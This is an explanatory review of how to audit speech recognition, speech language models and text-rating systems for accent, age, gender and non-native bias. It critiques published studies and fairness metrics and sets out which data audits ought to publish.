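The developer should also test groups that the remedy does not target. After fine-tuning for children, these include native adults, older adults, non-native speakers, speakers of other varieties of the language, and children of other ages or doing other tasks. The developer should set a limit in advance, such as an increase in error rate of no more than 1 point for any group. A small group's measured change can fall within that limit by chance, so the interval around the change matters as much as the change. If the interval runs from −3 to +5 points, the test has not ruled out serious harm.

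Keeping test speakers out of the training data means excluding altered copies of their recordings too, because a pitch-shifted recording still contains the speaker's words and pronunciation.

Fine-tuning may also change the kind of errors a model makes. The word track's transcripts gave the word a child meant to say, so a reading tutor that uses a model trained on them might miss mispronunciations. An auditor can count inserted words and speakers' mistakes that the model preserves for each group, before and after fine-tuning.

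## Auditing systems that judge or answer speech, and systems that read text

A speech language model is a large language model that takes audio as input. It can answer a spoken question or grade the speaker. Older voice assistants turned speech into text and passed on only the text, so if the transcript was correct, the speaker's accent couldn't affect later steps. A speech language model also receives the voice, so it can transcribe two people equally well and still give one of them worse advice or a lower mark. Word error rate (WER) doesn't measure this difference.

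Some companies already use AI to score interview answers for clarity, keywords or sentiment, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025).

An auditor can test a system that judges speech for counterfactual fairness by keeping the words the same, changing the voice and comparing the judgements. The auditor should run each recording more than once, because a model may give the same recording 3 out of 5 one time and 4 the next. A difference between voices is evidence of unfairness only if it is larger than this variation. The auditor should also have the model transcribe each recording, because a low mark for an accented answer could mean that the model misheard it, which is an ordinary recognition gap.

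### Wrong answers to spoken questions

*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, September 2026) reports a performance gap in commercial models that answer questions. The researchers used a Google speech synthesizer to read 120 short texts in 24 voices, six for each of four accents. They played the recordings, in four speaking styles, to one model from OpenAI and one from Google, and asked a comprehension question about each text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

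| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The OpenAI model's rate of wrong answers nearly doubled, from 6.2% with General American voices to 11.9% with Mandarin-accented ones. The audit doesn't show whether the models misrecognized the words or recognized them correctly and still answered worse. Shamsaie and Modarressi ran the recordings through a recognizer and remade the 3.1% with too many word errors, so the words were recoverable, but the two models may still have missed some. Comparing answers only on texts that a model had transcribed perfectly in every accent would distinguish the two explanations.

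They also measured how much a reply changed when only the voice changed, divided by how much it changed when the text changed. The ratio was 0.23 for OpenAI's model and 0.19 for Google's, where zero would mean the voice made no difference. However, the measure includes the pitch, loudness and speed of the spoken reply, so a model that only answered some people more slowly would get a higher ratio without giving them worse information.

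### How a voice can affect the answer

The same paper offers an explanation for such differences. In an encoder's internal representation of speech, some directions carry the meaning of the words and others carry the speaker's voice. If the two sets of directions overlap, any component that reads the meaning also picks up some of the voice. Under simplifying assumptions, Shamsaie and Modarressi prove that:

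average squared disparity ≥ *r*² × *d*² × *L* / *m*

Here *L* is the overlap, from 0 to 1, *d* is the distance between two groups' average positions, and *m* is the number of dimensions in each set of directions. The share of the component's reading that comes from the meaning directions is *r*². With no overlap, the lower bound on the typical disparity is zero. Whisper large-v3's encoder had an overlap of 0.51. With *m* at 8, as in the study, and *r* and *d* set to 1, the bound is √(0.51 / 8), or 0.25. An add-on module that reduced the overlap to 0.11 would lower the bound to 0.12.

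Across ten open encoders, overlap and measured disparity had a correlation of 0.93. The formula already implies that the two should rise together, so the correlation shows less than its size suggests. It also concerns differences inside the encoders, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google can check whether the same relationship holds inside their commercial models.

### Small differences in advice

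An earlier study, *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026), found weaker effects. It used voice cloning to ask 40 questions in six accents, with one male and one female voice per accent. Half the recordings contained hesitations. Three speech language models gave 2,880 answers in total, and a Gemini model rated each answer from 1 to 5 with no information about the speaker.

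Accent had no significant effect on ratings of helpfulness, competence, formality or condescension. For helpfulness, chance alone would produce differences this large about a third of the time (p = 0.33).

A second method compared answers in pairs. Answers to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192, with the rest tied, which gave a p-value of 0.007. This accent did worst of the six, and multiplying the p-value by six to allow for singling it out afterward gives about 0.04. All of these comparisons used only two cloned voices.

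Human ratings showed the clearest effects. Eighteen participants, who also did not know the accents, picked the most and least helpful answers from sets of four. They rated answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly lower than answers to American voices. However, answers to Indian voices ranked highest and answers to southern British voices ranked fourth, so the ratings did not simply favor native accents.

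Recognition errors can't explain the result for OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, which both had a lower WER for Eastern European voices (5.8%) than for any other accent. The third model, LFM2-Audio, had the widest spread in helpfulness. It was most helpful to southern British voices, for which its WER was 15.1%, and least helpful to Eastern European voices, for which its WER was 57.4%. Some of those errors arose because the model answered questions it was supposed to transcribe, but it may also have misrecognized some questions.

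Most of the poor answers were vague rather than rude. Eastern European women's voices received an answer rated 1 or 2 in 41.7% of cases, compared with 25.0% for southern British women's voices. Nearly all the low-rated answers came from OmniVinci and LFM2-Audio. Only four of Qwen3-Omni's 960 answers were rated that low, so choosing a better model would have helped these speakers far more than closing the gap within a weaker one.

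Asking a model whether it detects accents cannot replace this kind of test. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked the three models to name the accent in 180 recordings, the answer was "Mainstream US English" 171 times.

Effects are even smaller on multiple-choice questions. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on exam questions read by synthetic voices. With the answer options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 80% and 82% for American, British and Indian English. Compared with the American accent, the Indian accent lowered its score by 2 points with a male voice and raised it by half a point with a female voice. Reversing the order of the options lowered scores by up to 4.5 points in English.

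These figures conflict less with the September audit than they seem to. The audit found a gap between American and Indian accents of 2.6 points for OpenAI's model and 2.1 for Google's. Its largest gap was for Mandarin-accented English, which Wei and colleagues did not test. Their test had 400 questions per condition, so a 2-point difference is eight questions.

### Real recordings, but no native speakers

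All three of these audits used synthetic voices, but *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 406 people reading the same English paragraph. The speakers' first languages were Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. Twelve models processed each recording and carried out five tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or reviewing the speaker as a job candidate. Another language model then sorted the responses into categories, such as the type of hobby.

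The bias score measures how much the mix of categories differs between groups, from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). If a model suggests cooking to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and hiking to everyone else, the score is 20.

| Task | Average score | Models with a significant accent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.3 | 6 of 12 |
| Profiling a shopper | 11.7 | 3 of 12 |
| Writing a story about an imaginary person | 9.9 | 6 of 12 |
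| Casting the speaker in a film | 8.3 | 3 of 12 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 2.3 | 1 of 12 |

A high score doesn't always mean a real effect, because chance inflates this measure as it does other measures of spread. One Gemma model's score of 16.4 on hobbies was not statistically significant, while a Step-Audio model's score of 5.6 was. A difference also isn't always harmful. A suggestion to try cooking instead of hiking is a stereotype at worst, but a lower recommended salary costs the speaker money.

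The low score for job candidates can be consistent with the accent gaps in the September audit. Lin, Hirota and colleagues compared non-native groups only with each other, so the score would be zero if a model marked all six groups down equally relative to native speakers. The "interview answer" was also the same set paragraph for everyone, which gave the models little to assess. Four of the twelve models scored exactly zero, possibly because they gave nearly everyone the same review.

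### What synthetic voices can hide or add

Synthetic speech makes it easy to keep the words constant, but the audit then tests systems on the synthesizer's version of an accent. As with voice conversion, the software may garble the accent, which makes the measured gap too large, or shift it towards American English, which makes the measured gap too small.

*CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) found that listeners rated real recordings about equally natural whether or not they shared the speaker's accent. When synthetic and reprocessed speech was included, they rated their own accent as more natural. The paper suggests this is because most speech generators were trained mainly on US English, so their output suits American listeners best.

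Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that because OpenAI's model also shows a gap, their result doesn't come only from Google's model processing Google's own synthetic speech. They are right, but an unclear synthetic accent would hurt both companies' models. Using six voices per accent doesn't rule this out, since one program made all six and any flaw in its Mandarin accent would affect them all. Their synthetic recordings predicted gaps on real speech well for open encoders, but they did not test this for the two commercial models.

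An auditor can check whether the gap persists across at least two synthesizers. A better check is to record 30 or 40 real speakers per accent reading the same interview answers into the same microphone. These speakers will also differ in fluency and reading skill, but so do real applicants. If the real and synthetic recordings show gaps of similar size, the accent is a much more likely cause than the synthesizer.

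### Speaking tests and job interviews

When a system's output should not depend on the speaker's voice, auditors can test its fairness by changing only the voice. Speaking tests are harder to audit because pronunciation may be part of what they measure, and groups with different first languages may differ in skill.

Lin and colleagues' survey cites work by Loukina (2019) and Kwako (2023) showing that test takers' first languages affect automated speaking scores, which can keep some groups below the threshold for university admission or a scholarship. To tell whether such an effect is unfair, an auditor needs something to compare the scores with, usually marks from trained human raters. Suppose a test is marked from 1 to 5 and two first-language groups get these averages:

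| Group | Human raters | Machine | Machine minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |

The machine's scores differ by 0.9 points between the groups and the human raters' scores differ by 0.6, so the machine adds 0.3. Many tests have a pass mark, so those extra 0.3 points can affect who passes. If the pass mark is 3.0 and scores in group B have a standard deviation of 0.8, lowering the group's average from 3.0 to 2.7 cuts its pass rate from 50% to about 35%.

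Equal averages are not enough, because a machine could overrate a group's weak speakers and underrate its strong ones. The auditor should also check whether machine scores are equally close to human scores in each group, and whether equally skilled people get the same machine score whatever their first language.

Auditors often treat people with the same human score as equally skilled, but human scores contain chance error, which can create a false gap between groups. Suppose 80% of the variation in human scores within each group reflects real skill, and the true averages are 3.6 for group A and 3.0 for group B. Someone from group B with a high human score is more likely to have had a lucky rating than someone from group A with the same score. Among people with equal human scores, even a machine that measured skill perfectly would therefore score group B lower on average, by (1 − 0.8) × 0.6,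 or 0.12 points. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this false gap.

The human raters may also penalize an accent themselves, in which case a machine that copies them perfectly will pass the audit. Auditors can check for this by having other listeners write down what each test taker said. If the listeners understand two people equally well but the machine gives one of them a lower pronunciation mark, the machine is grading how foreign that person sounds. The people who set the test should decide whether it should grade that, and state their decision before the audit.

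Job interviews are simpler in principle, since few jobs require a particular accent. Lin and colleagues' survey also cites Hickman (2025), who found that commercial recognizers transcribed second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored interviews. How much this harms candidates depends on the scoring. If a system counts keywords, a missing *of* won't change the score, but transcribing the keyword *budget* as *bucket* will. Scoring each interview twice, from the machine's transcript and from a corrected one, shows how much recognition errors change the result.

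Even when the transcript is perfect, a candidate's phrasing can affect their score. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that language models scored hedged interview answers lower than unhedged answers with equivalent content. Its benchmark uses 100 pairs of questions and answers and changes one feature of the wording at a time. If second-language candidates hedge more often, perhaps because they are less sure of a word, they will lose marks. An auditor can test for this by removing the hedges from their answers and scoring the answers again.

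### Non-native writing

Grammar and word choice can affect how a system that reads text judges the writer, even though text carries no audible accent. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) measured this with emails that learners of Japanese had written to request a recommendation letter, ask for a later deadline or decline a request. Native writers had rewritten each email, so the two versions had the same content.

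Each of 1,536 native speakers of Japanese read one email and rated its writer on a scale from 1 to 5, knowing nothing about the writer. Learners' emails scored 1.11 points lower for fluency, which included clarity and precision. They scored 0.57 lower for status (whether the writer seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and 0.49 lower for solidarity (whether the writer seemed approachable, trustworthy and considerate).

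The fluency gap may be accurate, since learners do write less fluently. The gaps in intelligence and kindness are harder to justify, because grammatical mistakes in a second language have almost nothing to do with either. Part of every gap may also come from the study's design, because the native versions were rewrites of an existing email, and a second draft is often better than a first, whoever writes it.

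Six language models also rated learners lower on all three scales. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.62 points for status, slightly larger than the human gap, and 0.95 for fluency. The gaps were smaller for solidarity, where the largest was 0.38. But the models also used a narrower range of scores, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily make them fairer. If an employer interviews only the ten highest-scoring applicants, a small but consistent penalty can exclude as many learners as a large one.

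The models' written explanations would not have revealed the problem, because they rarely mentioned competence even when the scores for it differed. The models' scores also varied with the learner's first language, while the human ratings showed no significant variation. Orita and colleagues interpret this as people penalizing all learners alike. But each email had only about four human ratings, and one result fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), so people may also distinguish between first languages.

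Programs that try to detect AI-written text can also wrongly flag learners' work. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on human-written essays from an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as machine-written. Many detectors look for predictable wording, and learners with a small vocabulary tend to write more predictably. Detectors have changed since 2023, so schools can't use these rates to judge a current product.

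The relevant measure is the share of each group's honest writers who are wrongly flagged, because overall accuracy can hide the difference between groups. Suppose a school has 200 honest essays by learners and 800 by native speakers, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of the learners' essays and 1% of the native speakers'. It classifies about 97% of the honest essays correctly, but 20 of the 28 it wrongly flags are by learners.

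Evidence from academic publishing suggests that using a language model to correct their writing reduces the penalty for learners only a little. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* describes a study of nearly 80,000 peer reviews from a computer science conference. Bias against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken changed little after ChatGPT appeared. Interviews with 14 participants suggested that this may be because reviewers treat phrases typical of language models as a sign that the author is not a native speaker.

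### Children

The speech audits described here provide almost no evidence about children. The youngest voices in the September audit were those of young adults, and the studies of advice, exam questions and job candidates did not compare age groups. Tests of reading tutors and pronunciation models come closest, but they measure whether software catches a child's mistakes, not whether it would mark an adult differently for reading the same words in the same way.

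Changing only the voice is also a less suitable test for children. If a seven-year-old and an adult both ask why the sky is blue, a good answer to the child will be shorter and use easier words, so identical answers would be a fault. The auditor needs a standard for each age, such as whether the response is correct, answers the question the child asked and makes sense to children of that age. Teachers could judge this from written answers, without hearing the child.

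Some children may get no answer at all, which leaves the audit nothing to assess. Lin and colleagues note in their survey that software for working out who is speaking can merge children with other speakers or drop them altogether. An audit that plays one clean recording at a time will miss this, so at least part of it should test several children talking in the same room.

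## Comparing results across studies

A reader can compare two audits that use different bias measures if both publish a word error rate (WER) for each group. The reader calculates the gap between groups from these WERs, using the same formula for both audits.

The Dutch studies of 2021 and 2025 can be compared in this way. Feng and colleagues tested a hybrid system in 2021, while *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* tested a single network with no language model in 2025. The 2021 team augmented its training data, so the closest counterpart is the 2025 system with augmentation. On read speech, the word error rate for non-native adults was 56.9% in 2021 and 57.5% in 2025. For native teenagers it was 18.4% in both studies, and for adults in broadcast news it was 5.5% in 2021 and 6.9% in 2025.

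| Gap for non-native adults | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from native teenagers | 38.5 points | 39.1 points |
| Ratio to native teenagers | 3.09 | 3.13 |
| Difference from adult broadcast speech | 51.4 points | 50.6 points |
| Ratio to adult broadcast speech | 10.3 | 8.3 |

Changing the system moved the gap by less than a point, while changing the reference group moved it by 11.5 to 12.9 points. A reader who compared the first study's gap of 38.5 points with the second's 50.6 would think it had widened by 12 points in four years.

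When people talked to a machine, whether the gap grew or shrank depended on the reference group. It rose from 26.0 to 28.0 points when measured against native teenagers, but fell from 40.5 to 34.5 points when measured against adults' telephone calls.

Average WERs are comparable only if they weight the speaker groups the same way. The 2021 paper reports an average of 36.2% on read speech and the 2025 paper reports 37.2%, but the 2021 average gives the native groups more weight, apparently because they had more speakers. Counting all five groups equally, as the 2025 paper does, raises the 2021 average to 38.0%, so the newer system looks slightly better instead of slightly worse.

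The conversion assumes that both teams tested the same recordings. Their speaker counts match, but Feng and colleagues list exactly 12 hours and 21 minutes of speech for each of four groups, which looks more like a target than a measurement. The 2025 paper lists between 5.8 and 9.1 hours for each of those groups. One team may have trimmed pauses or left out recordings.

### What has to match

| Feature | How a mismatch distorts the comparison |
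|---|---|
| Recordings | Noise, microphones, tasks and sentence length change WER for everyone |
| Age bands | A year or two makes a large difference among young children |
| Transcripts | Verbatim references count hesitations that corrected ones leave out |
| Normalization | Spelling and contraction rules change the number of errors |
| Reference group | Teenagers and newsreaders give very different baselines |
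| Measure | A difference can shrink while a ratio grows |

Groups recorded doing the same task may still not be comparable. *Children's Speech Recognition through Discrete Token Enhancement* tested a medium-sized Whisper model on two standard collections of children's English, CMU Kids and MyST, and on a smaller collection from children bilingual in Telugu and English. In reading, WER was 32.1% for CMU Kids and 30.4% for the bilingual children, so the bilingual children seem to do slightly better. In spontaneous speech, WER was 12.9% for MyST and 50.6% for the bilingual children, a gap of almost 38 points. The collections differ in too many ways for either comparison to measure the effect of being bilingual.

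Results can differ even when studies use the same collection. For Whisper on Dutch children's speech from JASMIN, *Reading Miscue Detection in Primary School through Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) reports a WER of 9.8%. Fuckner and colleagues found 13.9% on the children's reading, and Lathouwers and colleagues 16.9%. The last two studies used the same version of Whisper, so their choice of recordings and their scoring probably explain most of the difference between them. The 2024 paper compares its 9.8% with a WER of 6.7% for adults in Common Voice and describes the difference as small. That 3.1-point difference is less than half the 7.1-point range across the three figures for children.

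Results for Dutch schoolchildren and English-speaking preschoolers can't be meaningfully compared, because the studies differ in almost every respect, including language and the ages compared. With Whisper large-v2, WER on read speech was 13.9% for native Dutch children and 8.0% for teenagers, a gap of 5.9 points. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a Whisper-based system with a WER of 18% for preschoolers aged 3 to 5 and 12% for adults, a gap of 6 points. The similar gaps don't show that age matters equally in both cases.

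The Dutch study compared children aged 7 to 11 with teenagers reading the same prepared passages. The English study used head-mounted cameras to record preschoolers' everyday talk, and its baseline was adults talking at preschool. If the children wore the cameras, the microphones were closer to them than to the adults, which could have raised the adults' word error rate and narrowed the gap.

The 18% figure is also a poor guide to preschoolers in general. On similar home recordings, WER ranged from 21% to 111% for children and from 30% to 37% for adults. Running one system on both age groups, with the same task and language, would give a more useful comparison than adjusting the published numbers.

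### Why studies disagree about gender

Researchers disagree about whether most earlier studies found women's speech easier or harder to recognize than men's. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most had found it easier, and Raes and colleagues say the same. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, which shares an author with the 2021 audit, reports that most found it harder. Reviewers also classify individual papers differently. Herron and colleagues list Tatman and Kasten's 2017 study among those with worse results for women, while the 2025 Dutch paper lists it among those with no significant difference.

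Small samples explain some of the conflict. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, tested a small Whisper model on the harder part of LibriSpeech, which has 17 women and 16 men. WER was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men, and they concluded that the model was biased against women. But Liu, Veliche and Peng tested a system on the same recordings, and its raw WER was about a third higher for men.

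With only 33 speakers, neither result is strong evidence. Liu and Peng ran a resampling test on the same people. If the small Whisper model's results vary as much from speaker to speaker as the results in that test, the margin of error for its gender gap is nearly 4 points, which is larger than the 2.6-point gap itself.

ElGhazaly and colleagues then fine-tuned the model eleven times, raising the share of women's recordings from 0% to 100%. Men had the higher WER in nine of the eleven versions, including the one trained on 10% women's recordings. They recommend using 60% to 70% women's recordings, but this apparent optimum may well be due to chance, because the results follow no clear pattern. For example, women's WER was 0.8 points higher than men's at a share of 40%, while men's was 0.4 points higher at 50%.

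In larger collections, men and women may differ in other characteristics. On Fair-Speech, men's WER was about twice women's, but the men were also much more likely to be African American. When Herron and colleagues compared men and women of the same ethnicity, age, first language and income group, the overall difference disappeared. The matched subgroups were small and their results varied widely, so this comparison does not rule out a modest difference.

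The gap between groups also varies with the type of speech. In the 2021 Dutch audit, WER in broadcast news was 5.5% for women and 5.4% for men, but in telephone calls it was 17.9% for women and 23.2% for men. Raes and colleagues tested Whisper on Dutch television and radio. With the medium model, women had a lower WER than men in news and political programs (15.7% compared with 19.9%) but a higher one in comedy, children's programs and informal talk shows (36.0% compared with 31.2%).

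Agreement between recognizers is weaker evidence of a gap between groups when all of them are tested on the same speakers, because a few unusual speakers could affect every result. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), for example, every system transcribed the same people and made more errors on men's read speech than on women's, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024), a study of gender gaps in multilingual recognizers, used software to group recordings by voice and then sampled across speakers so that talkative people would not dominate the sample.

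### A score for ranking systems

Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, propose a common yardstick, the Fairness Adjusted ASR Score (FAAS). They use a regression to estimate each group's WER on a tenth of the Fair-Speech recordings, then convert it to a score from 0 to 100:

group score = 100 × (1 − (E − B) / (W − B))

Here E is the group's estimated WER, B is the lowest of any group and W is the highest. For each characteristic, such as gender or first language, they average the group scores, apparently weighting each group by its share of the data. If the differences are statistically significant, they multiply the result by the p-value divided by 0.05. They average the results for all characteristics into a fairness score and combine it with the overall WER:

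FAAS = 10 × log₁₀(fairness score / WER)

The group score doesn't show the size of the gap, because the best group always gets 100 and the worst always gets 0.

| System | Native WER | Non-native WER | Score before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11% | 80 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 80 |
| C | 11% | 10% | 20 |

System B performs poorly for non-native speakers but scores as well as System A. System C scores far worse than either because its word error rate is slightly higher for the larger group.

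The significance penalty would probably separate A from B, but it would also make a system look less fair when more speakers are tested, because a larger sample usually lowers the p-value for the same gap. A p-value of 0.04 leaves 80% of the score, while 0.001 leaves only 2%.

Overall WER also largely determines the published ranking. Whisper medium ranked first with a WER of 6% and a fairness score of 57, ahead of Whisper tiny, which had a WER of 24% and a fairness score of 65. Whisper tiny would have needed a fairness score of about 210 to tie, but the maximum is 100. Ranking the five tested models by WER alone changes only the order of third and fourth place.

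FAAS reflects two value judgments, that halving the overall WER counts as much as doubling the fairness score and that larger groups matter more than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues advise researchers who use such composite scores to disclose their parameter choices.

Those choices can make identical results look different. *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (2025) uses the same weighted score as the later study of cleft speech, but sets both weights to 0.5. The system with WERs of 10% and 30% that scored −40 with weights of 1 would score −20 with these weights. Using equal weights also assumes that a one-point increase in the gap is as bad as a one-point increase in average error.

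### A pass mark

WER parity, the measure that Raes and colleagues propose, gives a verdict instead of a rank. A system passes if:

higher WER / lower WER ≤ 1 + ε

The paper sets the tolerance, ε, at 0.25. One of its sentences reverses the rule by calling a system unfair when the inequality holds, but the results follow the formula.

On the broadcasts as a whole, Whisper large passed the fairness test with a WER of 71.4% for men and 62.6% for women, while Whisper medium failed with 28.2% and 22.3%. Raes and colleagues call the large model the only one that was fair on every type of program, but say the medium model could be considered the best when accuracy counts. People who rely on subtitles would surely prefer the medium model, because its error rate is much lower for both men and women.

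The pass mark also doesn't account for whether a gap could be due to chance, which Raes and colleagues test separately. The medium model failed even though its overall gender gap on the broadcasts was not statistically significant.

Allowing one group up to 25% more errors than another, however many errors both have, is a value judgment. The broadcaster helped choose that limit, and deaf viewers or the people being subtitled might choose a different one. The WER a group needs to pass also depends on the reference group. In the 2021 Dutch audit, native children had a WER of 35.3%. They would have needed 23.0% or less to pass against teenagers, but 6.9% or less to pass against newsreaders.

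### What to publish

A later reader can recompute any of these measures if an audit publishes:

1. For each recording, an anonymous speaker code, the number of reference words, and the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions.
2. For each speaker, the characteristics used to form groups, such as age, first language and age of learning.
3. The reference transcripts and the system's output, before and after normalization, with the normalization and scoring code.
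4. The system's exact version and settings, or the test date for an online service.
5. The recordings used for training, where known, and for testing, with the reason for each exclusion.
6. The method of averaging and any weights, thresholds or tolerances.

With the first two items alone, readers can calculate group WERs, medians and intervals, and regroup the speakers. With the third, they can also use a different error measure or normalizer. A child's exact age, first language and school could together identify them, so some of these details may have to be shared only under a data-sharing agreement.

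*Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) comes closest to meeting every item on the list. It gives exact model versions and promises to release the speaker, reference, output and error rates for each segment, subject to restrictions on the original recordings. It also explains why releasing a model is not enough. Another Kurdish project released its model and test recordings, so anyone can rerun the test, but nobody can recompute its published WER of 24.26% without knowing how the team prepared and scored the text.

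*Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) recommends many of the same items, including error counts for every utterance. It also suggests counting empty outputs and repetition loops separately, which would help readers tell hallucination from ordinary mistakes.

Audits of children and second-language speakers publish less data than these two papers, which cover neither group. The two Dutch papers report a WER for every group, which made the conversion at the start of this section possible, but they don't report word counts. A reader therefore can't calculate the combined WER for the 2025 study's non-native teenagers and adults, and knows only that it lies between 49.6% and 57.5%. Ginjala and colleagues add intervals, but calculate them from recordings instead of speakers. Rai and colleagues report no group WERs, so a reader has to rerun the project's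 public code to get them.
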